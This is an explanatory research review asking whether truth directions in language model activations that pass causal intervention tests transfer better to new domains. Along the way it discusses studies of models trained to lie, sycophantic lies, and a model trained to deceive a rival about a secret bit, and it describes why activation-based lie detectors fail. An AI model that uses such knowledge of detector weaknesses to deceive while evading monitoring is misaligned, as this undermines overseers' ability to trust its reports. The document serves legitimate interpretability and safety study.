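# Does interventional validation predict how well truth directions work on new data?

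## Truth directions, probes and interventions on activations

A truth direction is a line in the internal activations of a large language model along which true and false statements separate. Researchers look for such directions because language models sometimes produce a falsehood even when other evidence shows that they have the right answer. A direction that separated true from false for every kind of statement would work as a lie detector, and pushing the activations along it might make a model more truthful. But directions that work almost perfectly on one kind of statement often fail on another. Some researchers therefore choose or check their directions by intervention, which means altering the activations while the model runs and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers have not settled whether directions that pass this check also work better on new kinds of statement.

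### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using information from the tokens before it, but not from those after it. These vectors are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector.

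Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at any point is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. An early layer's contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. This additive structure is why it makes sense to treat a piece of information as a direction, and to add or subtract that direction by hand.

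Most work on truth reads the residual stream at the last token, often the full stop, because only that position has received information from the whole sentence. The layer and token where the stream is read are together called the site. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to using the last token in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They argue that the Paris sentence becomes true or false at the word "France", and that the signal may not survive intact to the full stop.

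### What a probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers run a set of labelled statements through the model, save the activation h at one site for each statement, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w · h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. The weight vector w is the truth direction. Moving h along w raises the score, and moving it at right angles to w does not change the score. Fitting the probe does not change the model. Two common methods for finding w, logistic regression and taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, generally give different directions from the same data.

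The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost completely reversed. Accuracy, the other common measure, also depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". If all the scores rise by the same amount on new data, accuracy can fall sharply while AUROC stays the same.

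Transfer is performance on statements from a domain or format that was not used for fitting, such as when a probe fitted on sentences about cities is tested on Spanish vocabulary.

A near-perfect score on statements like those a probe was fitted to is weaker evidence than it seems. A probe with 4,096 weights can separate true from false statements in almost any small set, so researchers score it on sentences held out from the fit. But held-out sentences from the same template share the template's regularities. Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured one such regularity in *The Geometry of Truth*. Across their city sentences, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, since "France" is a likely ending for "The city of Paris is in". Across the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the likely ending after "The city of Paris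 is not in" but makes the sentence false. A direction that tracked likely text would therefore appear to track truth on the first set but misclassify much of the second.

### The negation failure

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained the first well-known truth classifiers in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained a classifier on activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Giving one of those models a few labelled examples and asking it directly did barely better than chance. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it had no single truth direction, but it appeared to transfer to new topics.

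In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method on the 33-billion-parameter model LLaMA 30b and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At the three late layers tested, probes trained without science sentences classified 81% to 83% of the original scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. About half of the negated sentences are true, so a probe that had simply stopped tracking truth would have scored around 50%. The lower scores suggest that the probes followed something whose relation to truth reverses when "not" is added.

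More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann retrained their probes on every affirmative set, including the facts whose negations were in the test, and added 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method without labels proposed by Burns and colleagues in 2022, which looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to one. Its accuracy was 50% to 57%, and in most cases the probes sorted sentences by whether they contained a negation.

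Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that was trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, and so labels a cow on sand a camel. They list other properties that would have fit the original data as well as truth did, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and can be easily verified online". Better data can rule out some of these but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already uncontroversial.

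Later papers disagree about how fundamental this failure is. *Truth is Universal* (2024) attributes it to probes fitted only on affirmative statements, which pick up both a direction that points from false to true for all statements and a second one that reverses for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that the failure depends on the layer. Their probe for affirmative city sentences is almost perfect on those sentences from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it has an AUROC of about 0 on the negated versions, which means it ranks false sentences above true ones. By the middle of the network, it works on both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that the failure depends more on the language model than on the probe.

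Papers from 2026 still report that probes fail to transfer, even in cases that don't involve negation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.95 within each domain tested, but about 0.55 when probes for ordinary truth were applied to sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that every activation-based detector performed much worse on models trained to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe built from bare factual statements can perform poorly just because the text is in a chat template.

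### Steering, patching and ablation

A probe shows that an outside observer can read truth off the activations, but not whether the model's own computation depends on the direction the probe finds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sum up this gap in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by saying that decodability is not causality. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts share prices by reversing an uncle's reliably wrong tips. The forecasts are good and rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them or trade on them. Levinstein and Herrmann follow the philosopher Harding in holding that a pattern of activations represents truth only if the model uses it, and an intervention tests whether it does.

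Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αd, with α setting the strength and the sign. Ablation removes the part of h that lies along the direction and keeps the rest; for a direction of length one, h becomes h − (h · d)d. (Many authors also use "ablation" for zeroing a whole component, such as an attention head.)

Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a couple of labelled examples followed by the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and recorded how strongly it preferred the answer "TRUE" to "FALSE". They ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago and saved the activations. Then they copied these into the Chicago run, one layer and token at a time. Copying moved the answer towards "TRUE" in three places: over the city's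 name, over the last word of the claim and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer is already formed. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the activations over the last word and full stop as holding the truth value of the claim.

### Where an intervention can enter

Calling a truth direction "causal" can mean quite different things in different papers, depending on the stage of the work at which the intervention took place.

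An intervention may be used only to choose where to look for a direction. Marks and Tegmark used the patching result above to decide where to fit their probes, at layer 15 over the full stop in LLaMA-2-13B. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), which is about emotional valence rather than truth, also extracts its steering vectors at the layer that patching showed to be most important. In both papers the direction itself still comes from labelled examples. Others choose the layer without an intervention. Ying and colleagues, for example, chose theirs by how well probes transferred among five types of truth.

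Researchers can also use interventions to choose between estimators, the methods that turn labelled activations into a direction. Marks and Tegmark fitted logistic regression, difference of means and contrast-consistent search at the same site and found that they classified about equally well. They favoured difference of means because steering along its directions changed the model's answers more. Each direction was still fitted from labels, and the intervention results were used only to choose the estimator.

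Distributed alignment search uses interventions to fit a subspace of a model's activations. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. In the base run, it replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the corresponding part from the source run. A hypothesis about how the model solves the task determines which answer the swap should produce, and gradient descent adjusts the subspace until the model gives that answer as often as possible. A direction found this way has a causal effect on the training pairs by construction, so observing that effect on the same pairs provides no further evidence about the direction.

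Finally, an intervention can test a direction after it has been found. Ying and colleagues used labels throughout to isolate some directions that classify well across many domains and others that classify well in just one. They then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each direction on 1,024 factual questions, to see whether the correct answer became more likely relative to a wrong answer of the same type.

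Evidence for one of these uses does not automatically support another. Suppose patching picks a layer and every probe at that layer transfers well. This result supports using patching to choose layers, but it gives no reason to prefer one direction at that layer to another, since all of them benefited equally from the choice of layer.

### The question, and three meanings of "reliable"

The question is whether, among directions with about the same AUROC in their own domain (A), those that cause larger changes in the model's output (C) lose less AUROC on other domains. The loss is A − B, where B is a direction's average AUROC on those other domains. Researchers measure C in several ways.

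Testing whether causal effect predicts performance on new data requires comparing directions with similar in-distribution AUROC. A badly estimated direction will tend to have a low in-distribution AUROC, a weak causal effect and poor performance on new data. In a pool of good and bad directions, causal effect would therefore predict performance on new data even if it added no information beyond in-distribution AUROC. A second criterion would be useful in the harder but common case where all the directions score above 0.95 in distribution, too close together for AUROC to rank them. The model and training data also have to stay the same, since more varied training data could improve both steering and transfer. Finally, causal effect has to be measured without data from the new domain for it to count as a prediction.

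B also depends on the labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that these record what people know, which may differ from what the model has stored. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model's training data may have included little or no text about Bissau. If a new domain is full of such statements, B will fall for every direction, even a good one.

In this report, a truth direction is reliable if it detects false statements in unfamiliar domains. Papers in this area also use "reliable" in two other senses, and they often present results about one sense as if they were about another.

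A truth direction steers reliably if adding it shifts the output in the intended way on inputs unlike those used to fit it. A direction can be good for detection but useless for steering. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a model's internal representations were close to perfect, but that intervening on them failed to correct its errors.

The other, which Huang and colleagues study, is predicting whether the model's own answer is correct. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two bounds. The researchers then change something irrelevant, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, and predict whether the model still answers correctly. The model is not given a true or false statement to judge, and the features used for prediction represent steps in solving the task, such as whether the price exceeds the lower bound.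 Huang and colleagues found that causally located features predict correctness under such shifts better than other internal features do. This is the closest result in the literature to a direct yes, but it answers a related, different question, because a feature that shows whether a model is carrying out a known procedure need not resemble a direction that separates true sentences from false ones.

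## Why a direction the model uses might hold up better on new data

The argument for interventional validation starts from the way probes fail. A probe fitted on labelled statements will use anything in the activations that goes along with truth in those statements, including things that stop going along with truth when the statements change. An intervention might separate what the model relies on from what merely happens to be there. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

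1. A correlational probe may read features that merely accompany truth in its training data.
2. The relation between those features and truth changes from one domain to another.
3. An intervention picks out the features that the model uses.
4. The model uses the same feature for truth in every domain.

If all four hold and two directions have the same AUROC in their own domain, the AUROC of the one that passes a causal test should drop less in other domains. Huang and colleagues start from a similar intuition that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably indicate how it will behave. Their claim is about the model's behaviour, but the argument about truth directions needs the same to hold for truth, and many of the argument's problems come from that step.

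### What accompanies truth, and whether it stays

There is strong evidence that probes read features that accompany truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests eight published linear probes on three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with another property, and every probe failed on at least one set. In the first set, the prompt contains worked examples that reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the likelier text. In the second, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, truth conflicts with obedience. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the candidate replies are "(13)", which is right but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad similarly think the true/false probes they tested follow proxies that only partly reflect truth.

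A probe can also give heavy weight to directions that have no real connection with the label. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens when a probe predicts a number by linear regression. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions and derive the weight that the fit puts on each:

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

c is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, σ² is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Even a direction unrelated to the target will have a small covariance with it by chance. Without the penalty, the fit divides this covariance by σ², so the weight can become very large if the activations barely vary along the direction. The penalty keeps the divisor from falling below λ/n.

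Some features that accompany truth in the training data stop doing so in some new domains. For example, adding "not" to Marks and Tegmark's city sentences reversed the sign of the correlation between the text's likelihood and truth. But another feature might accompany truth in every domain where anyone applies the probe. That feature would work well for detection, and discarding it because the model ignores it would be a mistake.

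### What an intervention picks out

Emneby and colleagues also ran the causal test. They fitted probes for the birth years of named people on activations from Llama-2-7B, then copied the component along each probe's direction from one person's activation into another's. If the model used that direction, its answer to "was born in 19…" should have moved towards the first person's decade. The unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error on its fitting data, 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised one. But after swaps along its direction, the squared error in the decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swaps along the penalised probe's direction reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by distributed alignment search, which fits its direction to intervention outcomes. The experiment didn't include new domains, and its target was a number rather than a truth value, so it supports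 only the claim that interventions can distinguish directions the model uses from those it doesn't, even when fit to the labels fails to do so.

Even when a direction has some causal effect, that effect may come from only a small part of it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a truth probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ablating the features closest to the probe's direction rarely flipped the model's behaviour. Ablating features chosen for how they activate as well as for their closeness to the probe flipped it nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

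A more basic limit is that an intervention can show that a model uses a direction, but not what the direction represents. If a model judges statements partly by how familiar they sound, steering along a familiarity direction will change its verdicts, so that direction will pass the test even though it doesn't represent truth. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports a similar problem in networks trained to predict how a physical system evolves. Some networks used the system's conserved quantity and had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 1.00. Others relied on a shortcut and fell to 0.14, although a probe could read the conserved quantity from their activations too. A causal test on the second group would have correctly identified the shortcut as what they used, so it would have been a poor way to find the conserved quantity.

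### Whether the model uses one feature everywhere

The fourth premise has the least support. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correct answers generally fail on new tasks, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The exception was three sets of factual questions, where probes fitted on one set worked on the others. By contrast, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes fitted on simple factual statements had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, than probes fitted on MMLU questions.

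Ying and colleagues offer a possible way to reconcile these findings. They fitted one probe on all their domains at once, and it did well on every one. At least one widely shared direction therefore exists, even though probes fitted on a single domain often miss it. How much the domains share also depends on the model's training. Transfer between ordinary truth and sycophantic lies was substantially better in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in the chat models made from them.

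All of this evidence concerns what a probe can read. A model could contain a direction that separates true from false statements in every domain and still produce its answers in each domain by some other mechanism. To test the premise, researchers would have to intervene along the same direction in several domains and see whether the effect persists.

### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians had worked out a version of this argument for ordinary data, with its assumptions spelled out. In *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) consider the problem of predicting a quantity Y from measurements X when the data come from several environments, such as different hospitals. They assume that some subset S* of the measurements has the same relation to Y in every environment e:

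Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

The coefficients γ* are zero outside S*. The noise εᵉ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the measurements in S*. The measurements may change in any way between environments.

Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y form such a set in a linear causal model, provided that the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y. The idea is that the process that turns the causes into Y keeps working the same way if nobody intervenes on it, however unusual its inputs become. The result requires the complete set of direct causes, because an incomplete set or a set of indirect causes may not have a stable relation to Y. The basic version also requires that no hidden variable affects both Y and the measurements.

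Their method uses this fact in reverse to find causes. It tests, for every subset of the measurements, whether a single regression with the same noise fits all the environments. It then keeps only the measurements that appear in every subset that passes. If each test has a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that all the measurements it keeps belong to S*. It may well keep none, and with data from only one environment it should keep none, because every relation is trivially constant there.

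Researchers who validate truth directions reason in the opposite order. They show by experiment that a direction is a cause, then hope that its relation to the label will be stable. The theorem about direct causes would justify this hope if its assumptions held.

### When a stable predictor is also a good one

A predictor can be equally bad everywhere, so stability alone isn't enough. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example that is simple enough to work by hand:

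X = A + H + ε₁

Y = X + 2H + ε₂

A is +1 or −1 and marks the environment. H is a hidden variable, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 5/3 because X also carries information about H.

Suppose that in new data a fixed shift t takes the place of A. Predicting Y as bX then has an expected squared error of

(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1

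With the causal coefficient, b = 1, the error is 5 for a shift of any size t. With b = 5/3, the error is about 3.2 + 0.44t², which is smaller until t reaches 2, twice the size of the shifts in the training data. The causal predictor is therefore completely stable but less accurate for moderate shifts.

Anchor regression is a compromise between the two. It writes r for the prediction error Y − bX and P(r) for the part of that error that the environment explains, then chooses b to minimise

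E[(r − P(r))²] + γE[P(r)²]

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary regression. As γ grows, the solution in this example approaches the causal coefficient. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the quantity being minimised equals the worst expected squared error over a range of shifts whose size depends on γ, which here is t² ≤ γ. The guarantee covers only shifts in directions along which the training environments already differ. They also give a case where the shift affects the hidden variable H instead of X, and the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression for shifts of every size.

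### A test on tabular data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested how much of this holds on real data. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one domain. For each task, they used existing research to pick out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome, then a wider group of "arguably causal" ones. For diagnosing diabetes, where the domains were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features counted as causal, including education and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. They then trained a range of standard models on each group of features, about 42,000 models for the main results, and chose among them by accuracy in the original domain.

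In all 16 tasks, models with access to all the features had the best accuracy in both the original and the new domains, within error bars. They also tended to lose less accuracy between domains. Their loss was significantly smaller than that of models using only causal features in 7 tasks, and larger in only one, predicting hospital deaths, where the model always predicted the most common outcome. Five tasks had features caused by the outcome, such as high blood pressure in the diabetes task, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Learning methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

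This counts against a general rule that causal predictors transfer better, but truth directions need a different comparison because the feature sets here were very unequal. In the two intensive-care tasks, models got either 5 causal features or all 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority class. Comparing truth directions that have the same AUROC removes this disadvantage.

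Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the supposedly causal features didn't have a stable relation to the outcome. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the features whose relation to income changed most between domains. Either the features were misclassified or hidden variables affected that relation. Many non-causal features were stable. Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data with one causal feature and several non-causal ones. Using all the features worked best when the non-causal ones kept their relation to the outcome, but the causal feature alone did better when that relation changed sign. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, only the idea that its assumptions are realistic for data like theirs.

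In recent theory, too, causal knowledge helps mainly when the shift is large. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study linear regression with a few labelled examples from the new domain and several candidate sets of invariant features. If the candidates' prediction errors in the new domain are too similar, no algorithm can reliably choose the best set from so few examples. Large shifts tend to widen the differences between those errors.

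This suggests testing truth probes on cases where an accompanying feature changes sign, such as negation. An ordinary change of topic may not have this effect. If causal validation helps at all, the advantage should be easiest to see on data like negated statements.

### Causes of the label and causes of the answer

However, the theory does not carry over directly to truth probes, because invariant causal prediction concerns the causes of Y, the variable being predicted. For a truth probe, Y is whether the statement is true, and a language model's activations don't cause a statement such as "Paris is in France" to be true. The label depends on the statement's wording and the state of the world, while the activations depend on the wording and the model's training. So a truth direction is not a cause of its label, however strongly it steers the model.

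Steering shows that a direction causes the model's output. If Y is that output, the theory would at most imply that the direction keeps a stable relation to the model's answers. Even this would be optimistic. Steering along one direction identifies one cause, while the theorem requires all the direct causes, and others may matter more in a new domain. Later layers may also respond differently to the same direction in a different context.

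The argument also assumes that the model's answer remains tied to truth in the new domain. This assumption fails whenever a model says something it does not represent as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes 8,916 responses to questions that three models answered both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset keeps only questions that the models answered correctly as assistants and falsely in character. A direction that controls what the model says in both settings would have to match the character's answers, so it would misclassify the flat-earther's claims as true.

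### A model with two features

The difference is easiest to see in a made-up model with just two features. Feature a equals truth on affirmative statements and its opposite on negated ones. Feature b equals truth on both. The model answers "true" when its answer logit, a number computed from the two features, is positive. That logit is 2a + 0b. With +1 for true and −1 for false, four statements give:

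| Statement | Truth | a | b | Logit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | true |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | false |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 | true |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | false |

A probe that reads a scores 100% on affirmative statements and 0% on negated ones. Feature a is still fully causal, since adding 1 to it raises the logit by 2 and ablating it leaves the model with no preference. It also predicts the model's answers in all four rows, including the two where the model is wrong. A probe that reads b scores 100% on both kinds of statement, but steering along b has no effect.

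Now suppose a researcher has only affirmative statements. The two features are identical on that data, so labels can't separate them, and a fit with a penalty on large weights will weight them equally. The resulting score, a + b, is zero on every negated statement, so its AUROC on those statements is 0.5. An intervention does separate the features, but it leads the researcher to choose a, which lowers the AUROC on negated statements to 0.

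If the logit were 0a + 2b instead, the same procedure would pick b and the AUROC would rise to 1. The probing data and the test are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the model answers negated statements correctly, and the researcher can't determine this from affirmative statements. A direction chosen because it controls the answer tracks that answer even when the model is mistaken or lying. This is a problem for lie detection, which has to work when the answer is false.

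A defender of the argument could reply that researchers should run the causal test on prompts that give the model no reason to mislead, such as a plain request to label statements as true or false. The test might then find the feature the model uses to judge truth when it answers honestly. If the model still computes that feature when it lies, a probe could read it even though it no longer affects the answer. This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on the model representing truth the same way when it lies as when it answers honestly.

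Some real cases look like feature a, including the early-layer probes from Poulis and colleagues that ranked negated statements in reverse. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created a cleaner case by training Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be detecting either. At the final layer, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with a rival. The task calls for the opposite bit in those conversations, so the probe's AUROC for the called-for answer was 0.994. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit, so that information was still present.

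The labels alone don't determine what a probe will track on new data. Two other models in Jayabahu's experiments had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, and probes fitted on their ally conversations still predicted the true bit in rival conversations, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The main experiments also state the bit in the prompt, so the successful probes may be detecting a stored copy of it rather than anything like a judgement of truth. Their success shows that the information can be read from the model's activations, but not whether the model uses it.

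### Four combinations

Causal effect and transfer are therefore separate properties, and a direction can have either without the other. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise lists "use" and "uniformity" across domains as separate requirements for saying that a model represents a belief. The two-feature model has an example for three of the four combinations:

| | Transfers | Fails on new data |
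|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Feature b, if the logit were 0a + 2b | Feature a, when the logit is 2a + 0b |
| **Inert** | Feature b, when the logit is 2a + 0b | A feature that accompanies truth only in the fitting data and that the model ignores |

The argument predicts that directions with similar AUROC in their own domain will mostly fall into "causal and transfers" or "inert and fails". A few exceptions wouldn't refute it, and related work has found some. Huang and colleagues, for example, found early-layer representations that had strong causal effects but were weak predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. Whether the prediction holds depends on how common such exceptions are, which in turn depends on the choice of new domains. The same directions could support the argument on domains where the model answers correctly and contradict it on domains where the model is wrong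 or lying.

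## How causal effect is measured, and when the measurement misleads

Researchers measure a direction's causal effect by steering along it, by swapping the component along it between two inputs, or by removing that component. These methods can give different results for the same direction. Swapping can change the output even if the model does not normally use the direction, and removal can leave the output unchanged even though the model was using it.

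### Steering by one class gap

Marks and Tegmark measure causal effect with the normalised indirect effect. They first rescale each direction θ so that the probe gives μ⁻ + θ the same score as μ⁺, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of the true and false statements used for fitting. Adding θ therefore shifts the probe's score by the difference between the scores of the average false and average true activations. Without this step, a direction could seem to have a stronger effect only because the intervention added a larger vector.

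They then give the model two labelled examples followed by a statement about the meaning of a Spanish word, and record D, the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They average D over true statements, over false statements, and over false statements with θ added to the activations at the end of the statement. The normalised indirect effect is

(D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

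Suppose D averages +0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises the false ones to +0.37. The effect is the rise of 0.77 divided by the original gap of 1.0, which is 0.77. A value of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model now labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. These averages are invented, but Marks and Tegmark did find an effect of 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B for a difference-of-means direction fitted on city sentences. Subtracting the same direction from true statements gave 0.90.

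The calibration fixes how far a push moves the probe's score, so how far it moves the activation depends on the direction. If a direction lies at 60° to the line between the two class means, the push that closes the gap in its probe's score is half as long as the distance between the means, because cos 60° = 0.5. A difference-of-means direction lies along that line, so its push always covers the full distance. A low effect for some other direction may therefore partly reflect a shorter push.

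The measure is also a ratio of averages, so an effect of 0.5 could mean that every statement moved halfway or that half of them moved all the way. The Spanish statements were not used to fit the direction, so the published values already measure how well steering transfers to a new topic. To predict detection on Spanish statements, one would have to compute the effect on held-out city sentences instead.

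### Swapping one component between two inputs

Researchers call the swap that distributed alignment search relies on an interchange intervention. The source input, not the researcher, sets the size of the push. With base and source activations h_B and h_A at the same site, and a direction v of length one, the patched activation is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

If v carries the truth value, a false statement that receives this component from a true one should get the answer "TRUE".

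Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, treat 100% as showing that the hypothesis faithfully describes the model's behaviour under the swaps tested. The score that indicates no effect depends on how the statements are paired. If the model answers correctly before the swap, a direction with no effect would score zero when every pair combines a true statement with a false one. It would score 50% if half the pairs matched true with true or false with false, because the predicted answer for those pairs is the original answer.

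Interchange accuracy counts only complete changes of answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, prefer a graded measure, the percentage by which a swap reduces the logit difference between the original answer and the alternative. At 100% the two answers are equally likely, and above 100% the alternative is more likely. Wu and colleagues object that this measure can exaggerate a trivial effect. If a swap lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that partial effects matter because several components often carry the same signal, so three components that each produce a 50% reduction could together reverse the answer. Studies can report both measures rather than choose between them.

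### Sufficiency and necessity

If steering or a swap changes the output, then changing the direction is sufficient to change the output, but the direction may not be necessary for the model's usual behaviour. For example, a model could hold two copies of a truth value, where altering either one can change the answer but the model can still perform the task if one is removed. Testing necessity means removing the direction and checking whether performance drops.

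Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran such tests on BERT, an earlier language model trained to fill in missing words, in *Amnesic Probing*. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected out the directions it used, fitted another probe to what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then checked how well the model still predicted words. Removing many directions harms the model regardless of what they contain, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in the main experiment, where it could see the words it was predicting.

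| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe found the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information clearly did harm. For grammatical dependency, removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage, so most of the loss came from the number of directions removed. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with how much harm removal did, although six properties are too few to establish much.

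The phrase result also shows how hard it can be to remove a property completely. Elazar and colleagues needed 18 rounds to remove this one, even though it has only two labels. If truth is spread out in a similar way, ablating one truth direction will leave much of the information in place, and the model's answers may stay the same for that reason alone.

### Why ablation can understate a direction

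Later layers may restore information even after it has been thoroughly removed at one layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, scoring only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. Removing it from one of the later layers lowered scores by 17 to 46 points. The projection removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers can rebuild the property from non-linear traces or related features. If a researcher ablates a direction at only one token, attention can also copy the same information from other tokens.

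When one component is ablated, others sometimes make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that one attention layer can compensate for another in this way. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this self-repair as imperfect and noisy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation based on true/false questions in four models. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Those neurons could influence 81 of the later directions under study, and 52 of these opposed the neurons' signal roughly in proportion to its strength, even in the unmodified model. Ablating the neurons removes both the signal and the opposition to it, which looks like repair even though nothing new has switched on. To test this, the researchers fitted a straight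 line to each direction's response at three signal strengths and used it to predict the response at intermediate strengths. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those intermediate strengths, depending on the model, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss should have produced a bend. The evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer.

Ahmad and colleagues also point out that ablation often fails to remove a signal in the first place. Suppose a component has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The neutral value is the midpoint, 2. Setting the component to zero overshoots the false value, so the true statement now looks false and the false statement looks even more so. They put every such intervention on a single scale,

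λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint, v is the value that the researcher sets, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own. A dose of +1 leaves the statement as it was, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the statement its partner's value. Setting the component to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one.

The usual formula for ablating a truth direction, h − (h · d)d, sets the component along d to zero. This is neutral only if zero lies midway between the typical values for true and false statements. Two equally important directions could therefore have different ablation effects just because their activations are centred differently.

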